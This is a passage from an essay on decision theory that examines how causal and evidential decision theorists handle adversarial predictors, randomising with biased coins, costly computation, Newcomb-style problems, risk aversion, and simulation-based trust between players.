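In some other games, threats can take the place of randomness. Hubáček and colleagues give an example in which each player can cooperate, show heads or tails, or punish. If both cooperate, they get 3 each. A player who shows heads or tails while the other cooperates gets 6. If both show heads or tails, they play ordinary matching pennies. A punished player gets at most −3. The players can cooperate until the last round and then each toss a coin. If either departs from this plan early, the other punishes until the end. A player who departs gains 3 once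 and then loses at least 3, so neither has a reason to depart. Each player needs only one random bit, however many rounds they play.

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer can't escape this way, since every dollar he gains comes from the seller. His ability to decline resembles the safe option in another of their games. Every equilibrium of that game requires one random bit per player per round and gives both players an average of 0, but each can also secure 0 without randomising by always choosing the safe option. A player with such an option can therefore protect himself without random bits, although he needs them to keep the game in equilibrium.

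### Fair bits from a biased coin

A buyer may have a coin that he suspects is biased. If the tosses are independent and the bias stays the same, he can still get fair bits from it with a method that goes back to John von Neumann. He tosses the coin twice, counting heads then tails as heads, and tails then heads as tails. If both tosses match, he ignores them and starts again. If q is the probability of heads, the two mixed results each have probability q(1 − q), so they are equally likely and he doesn't need to know q.

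The cost is the number of tosses he throws away. Each pair gives him a bit with probability 2q(1 − q), so on average he needs

2/(2q(1 − q)) = 1/(q(1 − q))

tosses per bit. For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, this is 1/0.24, or about 4.2. The last column of the table gives the lowest average that any method could achieve, which is 1/H(q).

| Probability of heads | Tosses per fair bit with the pairs trick | Fewest possible |
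|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 4.2 | 1.03 |
| 0.75 | 5.3 | 1.23 |
| 0.90 | 11.1 | 2.13 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 12.4 |

The trick fails if the tosses depend on each other. If someone tries to invent a random sequence but alternates between heads and tails, he produces the same mixed pair every time, so all his bits are identical. People tend to switch too often when they invent sequences, which is a milder version of this problem, and pairing their choices doesn't remove it.

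A player who gets only one biased toss per round has too few to discard most of them. Gossner and Vieille (2002), in *How to play with a biased coin?*, found the best he can do in a long game where the guesser never sees the coin. If he copies a 60–40 coin directly, he loses 20 cents per round to a guesser who always calls heads. But each toss contains about 0.97 bits of randomness, so he can combine the tosses from one stretch of rounds to produce nearly fair plays for almost all of the next. Their result implies that his long-run loss in matching pennies can be as low as 1 − 0.97, or about three cents per round.

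Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, added a guesser who gets some information about the coin. They proved that only the bits she still doesn't know count. Suppose the coin is fair, but she sees each toss with probability one half. The player then has half a bit per round, and even his best method loses 50 cents per round in the long run. Finding out which tosses she saw doesn't help him.

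### Games in which randomising has a price

Even a player who can randomise may find that doing so takes too much computation to be worthwhile. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, studied games in which players choose programs and the computation those programs do reduces the players' payoffs. They found that rock-paper-scissors may then have no equilibrium.

In their example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Using a program that always makes the same move subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, and using one that randomises subtracts 2. Suppose there were an equilibrium in which one player randomised. He could instead always play the move that beats his opponent's most likely one. He would do at least as well in the game and lose 1 less to computing, so neither player can randomise in equilibrium. But if each player always makes the same move, at least one of them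 would do better with a different move. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

The argument works however small the extra cost of randomising is, as long as the three fixed moves cost the same. Against an opponent who plays each move equally often, every move does equally well, so randomising brings no gain to offset its cost. A follower of CDT refuses to pay for a coin for a similar reason. If the cost is tiny, though, the players can come close to an equilibrium. When both randomise evenly, neither can gain more than the extra cost by switching to a fixed move, which may be too little to make them switch.

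Even if coin tosses are free, an agent with limited time can't produce every probability exactly. After T tosses of a fair coin there are 2^T equally likely results, and a program can assign only a whole number of them to rock. Since 2^T isn't divisible by three, rock can't have a probability of exactly one third. The buyer who used two tosses at a time to take B1 two thirds of the time faces the same limit, because he must start again whenever he gets two tails and could in principle go on forever. In practice this hardly matters, because he could stop after ten failed attempts and take B1, which would happen in fewer than one in a million sales.

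Halpern and Pass use these costs to explain why tennis players and penalty takers randomise imperfectly. In their view, a sequence only needs to look random to an opponent who will put limited effort into predicting it. A tennis receiver has little time to calculate during a match. The seller of boxes can spend a day on her prediction, and higher stakes justify more effort, so patterns that are safe in tennis may cost the buyer money.

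### When randomising is justified

People may have an easier source of randomness than coins. Arntzenius doubted that anyone has a chance device in his brain, but Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, points out that neurons in the cortex fire in patterns that look genuinely random once their average rate is fixed. Icard considers it an open question whether people can use this randomness to make choices. He also cites a 1992 experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu, in which people playing a competitive game for money produced sequences that passed fairly strict statistical tests for randomness. In most earlier experiments, researchers had asked people to produce random sequences, and the results contained many obvious patterns.

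An agent with settled probabilities and unlimited memory can never expect to do better by using a random device than by choosing the best available option, even if the device is free. Icard accepts this familiar argument but describes two kinds of agent to whom it doesn't apply.

Icard describes an agent who has run out of time to think and whose best option so far involves randomising. His example is a penalty kicker. If the kicker could work out which way the goalkeeper was more likely to dive, he should shoot the other way. But he has only a moment to decide, and a random shot gives him at least an even chance of choosing the right side. Icard also considers opponents who are good at predicting people's choices, because an agent facing one finds it hard to settle on any probabilities.

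The buyer in the Adversarial Offer is in a similar position. If he tosses a coin that the seller can't predict, he gains on average whatever she predicted, whereas choosing a box himself loses him a dollar if she predicted that box. This gives him a good reason to toss the coin, but only until he settles on probabilities for her predictions that make one box look better.

In Icard's other case, an agent with limited memory can benefit from randomising even if thinking takes him no effort. Suppose a coin lands heads either 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After each toss, the agent guesses which kind of coin it is, but he can remember only his current guess. Without randomising, the best he can do is guess 99 per cent until the first tails and 90 per cent from then on. His guess has about a 68 per cent chance of being right after 100 tosses, but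 only 57 per cent after 200, because even the 99 per cent coin eventually lands tails. If he instead switches back to guessing 99 per cent with a probability of about 3 per cent whenever he sees heads, he will be right about 77 per cent of the time, however long he continues. More memory would also help him, because he could then count the tails.

Choosing a box once takes no memory, so this second reason doesn't apply to a single sale. It matters more in a long series, as an experiment with pigeons illustrates. In 1993, Armando Machado rewarded pigeons for producing every short string of left and right key presses equally often. For strings of two, repeating left-left-right-right is a perfect solution, and pigeons learned it. For strings of three, the shortest perfect pattern has eight presses, and none of the pigeons found it. Nearly all of them ended up producing sequences that statistical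 tests couldn't distinguish from coin tosses.

The eight-press pattern would have earned the pigeons just as much food, but it would be useless to a buyer of boxes, because a seller who recognised it could predict every choice he made. The pigeons' random pressing would protect him much better.

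## What an unpredictable agent gives up, and the alternatives

An agent who acted on random bits would sometimes take a worse option than he had to, even if generating the bits took no resources. People who reward predictable behaviour would also find him hard to predict. A causalist who recommends unpredictability has to weigh these drawbacks against the protection it gives, and compare it with ways of avoiding the loss that don't require randomizing.

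### The cost of mixing unequal options

Suppose one option is worth v and another is worth g less. An agent who takes the worse option with probability w gets, on average,

(1 − w) × v + w × (v − g) = v − wg.

Randomising therefore costs him the gap between the options multiplied by his chance of taking the worse one.

For example, a shopkeeper can carry his takings to the bank by a ten-minute route or a sixteen-minute route. If he tosses a coin each day to choose, his walk is on average three minutes longer than necessary. This may be worthwhile if a thief is watching him, but otherwise it wastes time.

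A buyer of boxes can waste money in the same way. With prizes of $3 in B1 and $6 in B2, his minimax mix is to take B1 two thirds of the time, which brings in $2 on average whatever the seller predicted. If the seller is only guessing, and predicts each box half the time, he doesn't need this protection against being predicted. B1 then brings in $1.50 on average and B2 brings in $3, so by keeping to his mix he takes the worse box two thirds of the time and gives up 2/3 × $1.50 = $1 per purchase.

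### Predictors who reward a steady choice

Unpredictability can cost much more when a predictor rewards one particular choice. Neal mentions a version of Newcomb's problem by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which an agent can decide to take one box with any probability p. If the predictor expects him to do so, it puts the million in the opaque box with the same probability. An agent whose p the predictor foresees receives an average of

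p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

Someone who reliably takes one box gets $1,000,000, while someone who decides by tossing a fair coin gets $500,500 on average. Each percentage point by which an agent lowers p, his probability of taking one box, costs him an average of $9,990. He could profit by occasionally taking both boxes with the predictor who put in the million whenever one box was the more likely choice, but he can't do so here.

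A follower of CDT does not count this loss as a reason to be reliable. If m is his fixed probability that the million is already there, choosing p is worth

m × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

Only the second term depends on p, and it is largest when p is 0, so he takes both boxes for certain and averages $1,000. If he could commit himself before the predictor examined him, he would set p to 1. Committing to a coin toss instead would raise his average by only half as much.

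Neal shows that randomising may also be the best policy in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of a participant's thoughts. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the predictor runs 25 simulations and goes by the majority. Each simulation makes its own random draws and, one time in ten, gives the opposite of the resulting choice.

If the participant always takes one box, each simulation does so 90 per cent of the time, and the majority is almost never wrong. If he instead takes both boxes one time in 16, each simulation takes one box 85 per cent of the time, and the majority still favours one box in all but about 17 cases in a million. On average, those cases cost him about $17 and the extra $1,000 gains him $62.50, so he is about $46 better off. A causalist has a reason to consider how his choice affects the million, since he may be one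 of the simulations.

A fair coin would still serve him badly. The simulated choices would split evenly on average, so the majority would be equally likely to favour either option, and he would again average $500,500.

### Trust between players

People may also refuse to deal with someone they can't predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) study games in which one player, Bob, sends a robot to act for him. The robot stands for any program. The other player, Alice, can pay a fixed cost to analyse the robot before she decides what to do.

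If she analyzes the robot by pure-strategy simulation, she learns exactly what it will do, including the results of its random draws, whereas mixed-strategy simulation gives her only the probabilities. Against a robot that chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, she can win every game with pure-strategy simulation, but mixed-strategy simulation doesn't help her.

In their main example, the robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If she agrees, it either splits the profit, giving each player $20,000, or keeps her $100,000. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Without simulation, Bob always does better with a robot that keeps the money, so Alice refuses. A robot that decided by a fair coin would not persuade her either, because she would expect to lose

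0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $20,000 = $40,000.

Suppose an analysis costs Alice $2,000. With pure-strategy simulation, the game has an equilibrium in which both players gain. The payoffs imply that Bob sends a dishonest robot 2 per cent of the time. Alice checks 80 per cent of the time and otherwise lends without checking. On average, she gains $17,600 and he gains $20,000.

Mixed-strategy simulation doesn't have this benefit. If Bob sends a robot that always splits the profit, he can do better with one that splits it 99 per cent of the time, since Alice will still lend to it. He can lower this to about 83.3 per cent, where she just breaks even on the loan. He doesn't need to leave her enough to cover the cost of the analysis, because she has already paid it when she decides. Analysing the robot can then only lose her money, so she stops. Without the check, Bob goes back to sending a dishonest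 robot, and she refuses to lend.

Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that mixed-strategy simulation never helps in games where the robot sees what Alice has done before it acts. They also show that it is NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. No known method solves all NP-hard problems quickly, so they don't expect to find a simple rule that covers every game.

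Alice's prospects improve in an extended version where she can trust the robot partially. This safer arrangement pays each player $10,000 if the robot is honest. If it isn't, Alice loses only $25,000, which goes to Bob. The robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. Bob now has a reason to keep its honesty at about 88 per cent or higher, because he earns more when Alice trusts it fully, and below that level she would respond to the analysis by trusting it only partially. At 88 per cent, she expects to make about $5,900, which is more than the analysis costs.

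With a cost of $2,000, the payoffs imply an equilibrium in which Bob sends this robot 92 per cent of the time and a completely dishonest one the rest of the time. Alice analyses the robot about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts it partially without analysing it. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

Sometimes an agent needs to be predictable in one respect and unpredictable in another. Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation can be better than pure-strategy simulation when the simulated player needs some privacy. Suppose Bob's robot must also set a four-digit password for his bank account. Pure-strategy simulation would reveal the password to Alice, so Bob might refuse to let her analyse the robot. Mixed-strategy simulation would show her only the probabilities of the robot's choices. If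 the robot picks the password at random, she can then check whether it is likely to split the profit, but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the password.

Bob may be able to influence how easily others can analyse his robot. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that he might obscure its design when he faces an adversary and, when he wants to be trusted, make it easier to understand or even subsidise the analysis. An agent who deals with both lenders and sellers of boxes would want only the lenders to understand its design, which is difficult if the lenders share what they learn.

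### Declining the offer

The simplest way to avoid the loss in the Adversarial Offer is to decline, as EDT recommends. The buyer can then be perfectly predictable and still keep his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention several other theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and would also decline here. A causalist who followed any of them would have to give up taking both boxes.

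EDT has problems too. The example of the gene and the pleasant habit is best known as a case about smoking, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Almost everyone agrees that a person who enjoys smoking should smoke here, but a simple application of EDT implies that she should not. EDT's defenders reply that the lesion causes smoking by making people want to smoke. Once she notices that desire, she already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no further evidence.

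Neal changes the example to block this reply. Everyone now wants to smoke, and the lesion affects which decision theory people follow. A follower of EDT would then apparently pay to find out whether she had the lesion, although she would smoke whatever the result. Neal finds this clearly irrational.

A predictor can also extract money from followers of EDT. In a case Stuart Armstrong discusses in his post *ACDT*, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true and whether she would pay him $1,000 if he wrote to her. He sends a letter if the rumour is false and she would pay, or if it is true and she would not. The letter explains this rule.

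A follower of EDT pays, because if she does, she can be sure she has no termites. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying won't affect the termites. Suppose one house in ten has termites and the predictor is never wrong. Homeowners who would pay receive the letter whenever their house has no termites, so they lose an average of $900 to the predictor. Those who would refuse pay nothing and have termites just as often. A follower of EDT can say that paying was good by her own standard, but a follower of CDT can say the same about buying a box.

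A causalist who switches to EDT because of the boxes therefore accepts losses elsewhere, including in Weatherson's case.

### Judging each option by its worst probabilities

Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest a way for the buyer to decline the offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They point out that he may not have good grounds for assigning a single probability to the seller having predicted B1. He could instead consider several probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across them.

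Suppose his probabilities that she predicted B1 range from 0.25 to 0.75. At the upper end, B1 has a 0.25 probability of being full, so its expected value after the price is −$0.25. At the lower end, the same is true of B2. Declining is worth $0 whatever she predicted, so he declines. He also has no reason to pay on Monday to cancel the sale. In Newcomb's problem, he still takes both boxes, because they are worth $1,000 more than the opaque box alone under every probability.

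The range has to be wide enough. If it runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, each box is worth at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, and he buys. A range from 1 − a to a, where a is the seller's accuracy, would protect him against any equal prize X. The worst value of each box would then be

(1 − a)X − 1,

which is negative exactly when she would make a profit. But the ends of this range are the probabilities he would have if he were certain to take B2 or certain to take B1. CDT normally ignores what his choice reveals about her prediction, so a causalist would need some other reason to include them.

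This version of CDT also values a coin toss differently. Choosing a box with a fair coin that the seller can't predict is worth $0.50 under every probability in the range, while either box alone is worth −$0.25 at worst. So before the toss, the buyer strictly prefers using the coin and might pay to do so. But if it lands heads and he is free to reconsider, he again judges B1 by its worst probability and declines. To benefit from the coin, he would have to commit in advance to acting on the result.

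One objection concerns complementary bets, where one wins whenever the other loses. The boxes are roughly like this, since B2 is full whenever B1 is empty. Some philosophers think a rational agent should accept at least one of two such bets when the terms are good enough, as anyone who maximises expected utility with a single probability does. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite Seamus Bradley, who rejects this requirement for agents with several probabilities. He argues that rejecting it allows them to avoid Dutch books, though these are very different from the exploitation discussed here.

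The buyer's caution can also cost him money when nobody has predicted his choice. Suppose he knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 25 and 75 per cent. He would refuse to pay $1 for a ticket that pays $3 if the coin lands heads, and would also refuse a $1 ticket that pays $3 if it lands tails. Someone who considered heads and tails equally likely would expect to gain 50 cents from either ticket.

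### Choosing a policy in advance

The buyer who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's sale loses money because his choices on the two days are inconsistent. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a variant of causal decision theory called policy-CDT, in which he follows the complete plan he would have committed to at the start. He doesn't need to be able to commit himself, because under policy-CDT he acts as if he had.

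On Monday he compares four plans: pay to cancel, buy B1, buy B2, or do nothing on either day. Doing nothing certainly leaves him 20 cents richer than paying, so he never pays. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and if he treats it as fixed, buying one of the boxes still looks better than doing nothing, as in the original offer. Policy-CDT prevents the sure loss, but he still has an expected loss of 25 cents on a single offer.

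He would also avoid the expected loss if he chose his plan before she made her prediction, since the plan could then influence what she put in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate a difficulty with this approach. On Thursday an agent decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday a predictor scans the agent's brain, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. If policy-CDT evaluates plans from just before the first decision, the peppermint decision moves the starting point to before the scan. The agent should then take one box, although she should take both if nobody offers her a peppermint.

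The same would happen in the sale. A buyer would decline the boxes if they had been offered a peppermint the day before the prediction, and would buy otherwise. Few causalists would want the choice to depend on the offer of a peppermint.

Policy-CDT faces a further difficulty if the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20 to keep him out of the sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unclear what the couple should do under policy-CDT, since neither of them makes both choices.

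### Aversion to risk

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that a causalist who dislikes risk can choose the safe $40 envelope over the two boxes in Spencer and Wells's problem. Solomon uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent starts with the value of an option's worst outcome, then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to uncertain improvements.

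Suppose the agent thinks it 50 per cent likely that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope and 25 per cent likely that he expected each box. Either box then has a 75 per cent chance of holding at least $50 and a 25 per cent chance of holding $100. Its ordinary expected value is $50, but its risk-weighted value is only

0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25,

so she takes the envelope. If she also revises her beliefs as she deliberates, she ends up indifferent between all three options. With the same r and a predictor she considers 90 per cent accurate, she then gives herself about an 85 per cent chance of taking the envelope.

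Solomon admits that this doesn't work for every set of beliefs. If the agent is confident enough that the Frustrater expected her to take the envelope, a box looks better again. Solomon argues that causalists needn't mind, because the case for always taking the envelope depends on treating her choice as evidence of the prediction, which they reject.

The same rule gives an uneven result in the Adversarial Offer. If p is the probability that a box is full, the buyer values it at

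−$1 + p² × $3.

If he considers both predictions equally likely, each box is worth −$0.25 to him and he declines. If he is 65 per cent sure the seller predicted B1, B2 is worth about $0.27 to him and he buys it. He may also find it hard to stick to declining, because once he is sure he will decline, he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that both boxes are full, which makes each worth at least $0.69 to him.

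The seller can also offer a larger prize. This buyer always thinks at least one box is 50 per cent likely or more to be full, so he is sure to buy when the prize is above $4. For a risk-neutral buyer, the threshold is $2. A seller who is right 90 per cent of the time can offer $5 and still make $1 − 0.1 × $5 = $0.50 per sale. To profit from a guaranteed sale to a buyer this cautious, she must be right more than 75 per cent of the time, so risk aversion protects him only against weaker predictors.

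This risk aversion also makes him refuse a bet that costs $1 and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads, even when nobody could have predicted the result. Philosophers disagree about whether such caution is rational after accounting for the falling value of extra money. Solomon takes no side, but says that causalists who think it irrational can dismiss the attraction of the envelope as a mistake. In the sale, however, a buyer who rejects risk aversion as irrational again loses 25 cents on average.

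Risk aversion does not help with Ahmed's story about Death and the coin. The three options, going to either city or tossing the coin, have the same worst outcome. When Death seems equally likely to be in either city, they also offer the same chance of survival, so a risk-averse causalist is indifferent between them, like any other causalist. Solomon thinks this supports using risk aversion to explain the envelope problem, because an appeal to risk should not solve cases in which no option is safer than the rest.

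### Learning from losses

A causal decision theorist can remember losing money on every previous purchase and still expect to gain from the next one. In Armstrong's repeated game, he therefore keeps playing forever against a perfect predictor. *ACDT* describes an agent who would learn to stop playing.

In one standard form of CDT, the agent draws a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, he removes the arrows that lead into his decision and works out what would follow from the act. Armstrong's agent does this too, but also considers diagrams with extra arrows from his decision to other things, including the prediction. He learns from experience which diagram forecasts events best, then chooses the act with the best results according to that diagram. An arrow to the prediction may simply reflect that somebody can predict him, so it needn't mean that he can influence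 the past.

After a few rounds of the repeated game, the agent learns that the predictor's word tends to match his own, and leaves. A buyer of boxes could likewise learn that whichever box he takes is usually empty, and that a coin he had considered unpredictable wasn't protecting him.

This knowledge can be expensive. By the formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, the buyer needs about 24 purchases to establish that a seller is right 75 per cent of the time, and in the original offer he loses an average of $6 in total over those purchases. If she is right 51 per cent of the time and offers a $2.02 prize, he needs about 15,000 purchases and loses about $150. He loses less on each purchase but more in total, because a small edge takes so long to detect. He could stop on weaker evidence, but then he would sometimes stop buying from a seller who had no edge.

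A buyer who meets the seller only once has no losses of his own to learn from. He could look at what happened to other buyers, but Armstrong's agent must first learn that their results are relevant to him. Armstrong admits that the method is inelegant and slow. He suggests giving the agent better initial beliefs, so that evidence that would convince us of a predictor's accuracy would also convince the agent. A buyer with such beliefs could decline the first offer.

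The possible arrows can also mislead him. In the termite case, he has to consider that paying the $1,000 might keep his house free of termites. He may need to see many similar letters before he rules this out, whereas under ordinary CDT he would refuse immediately. And once he has learned that the prediction follows his choice, he takes one box in Newcomb's problem, so he keeps CDT's way of calculating but gives up two-boxing, the choice for which the theory is best known.

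### Results in the $3 offer

The table gives the buyer's average result in the original $3 offer and in the variant where the seller empties both boxes after a coin toss.

| What the buyer does | What the seller does | His average result |
|---|---|---|
| Follows CDT and chooses a box predictably | Predicts his choice 75 per cent of the time | −$0.25 |
| Declines | Makes any prediction | $0.00 |
| Chooses a box with a fair coin | Fills one box without foreseeing how the coin will land | +$0.50 |
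| Chooses a box with a fair coin and still buys it | Empties both boxes | −$1.00 |
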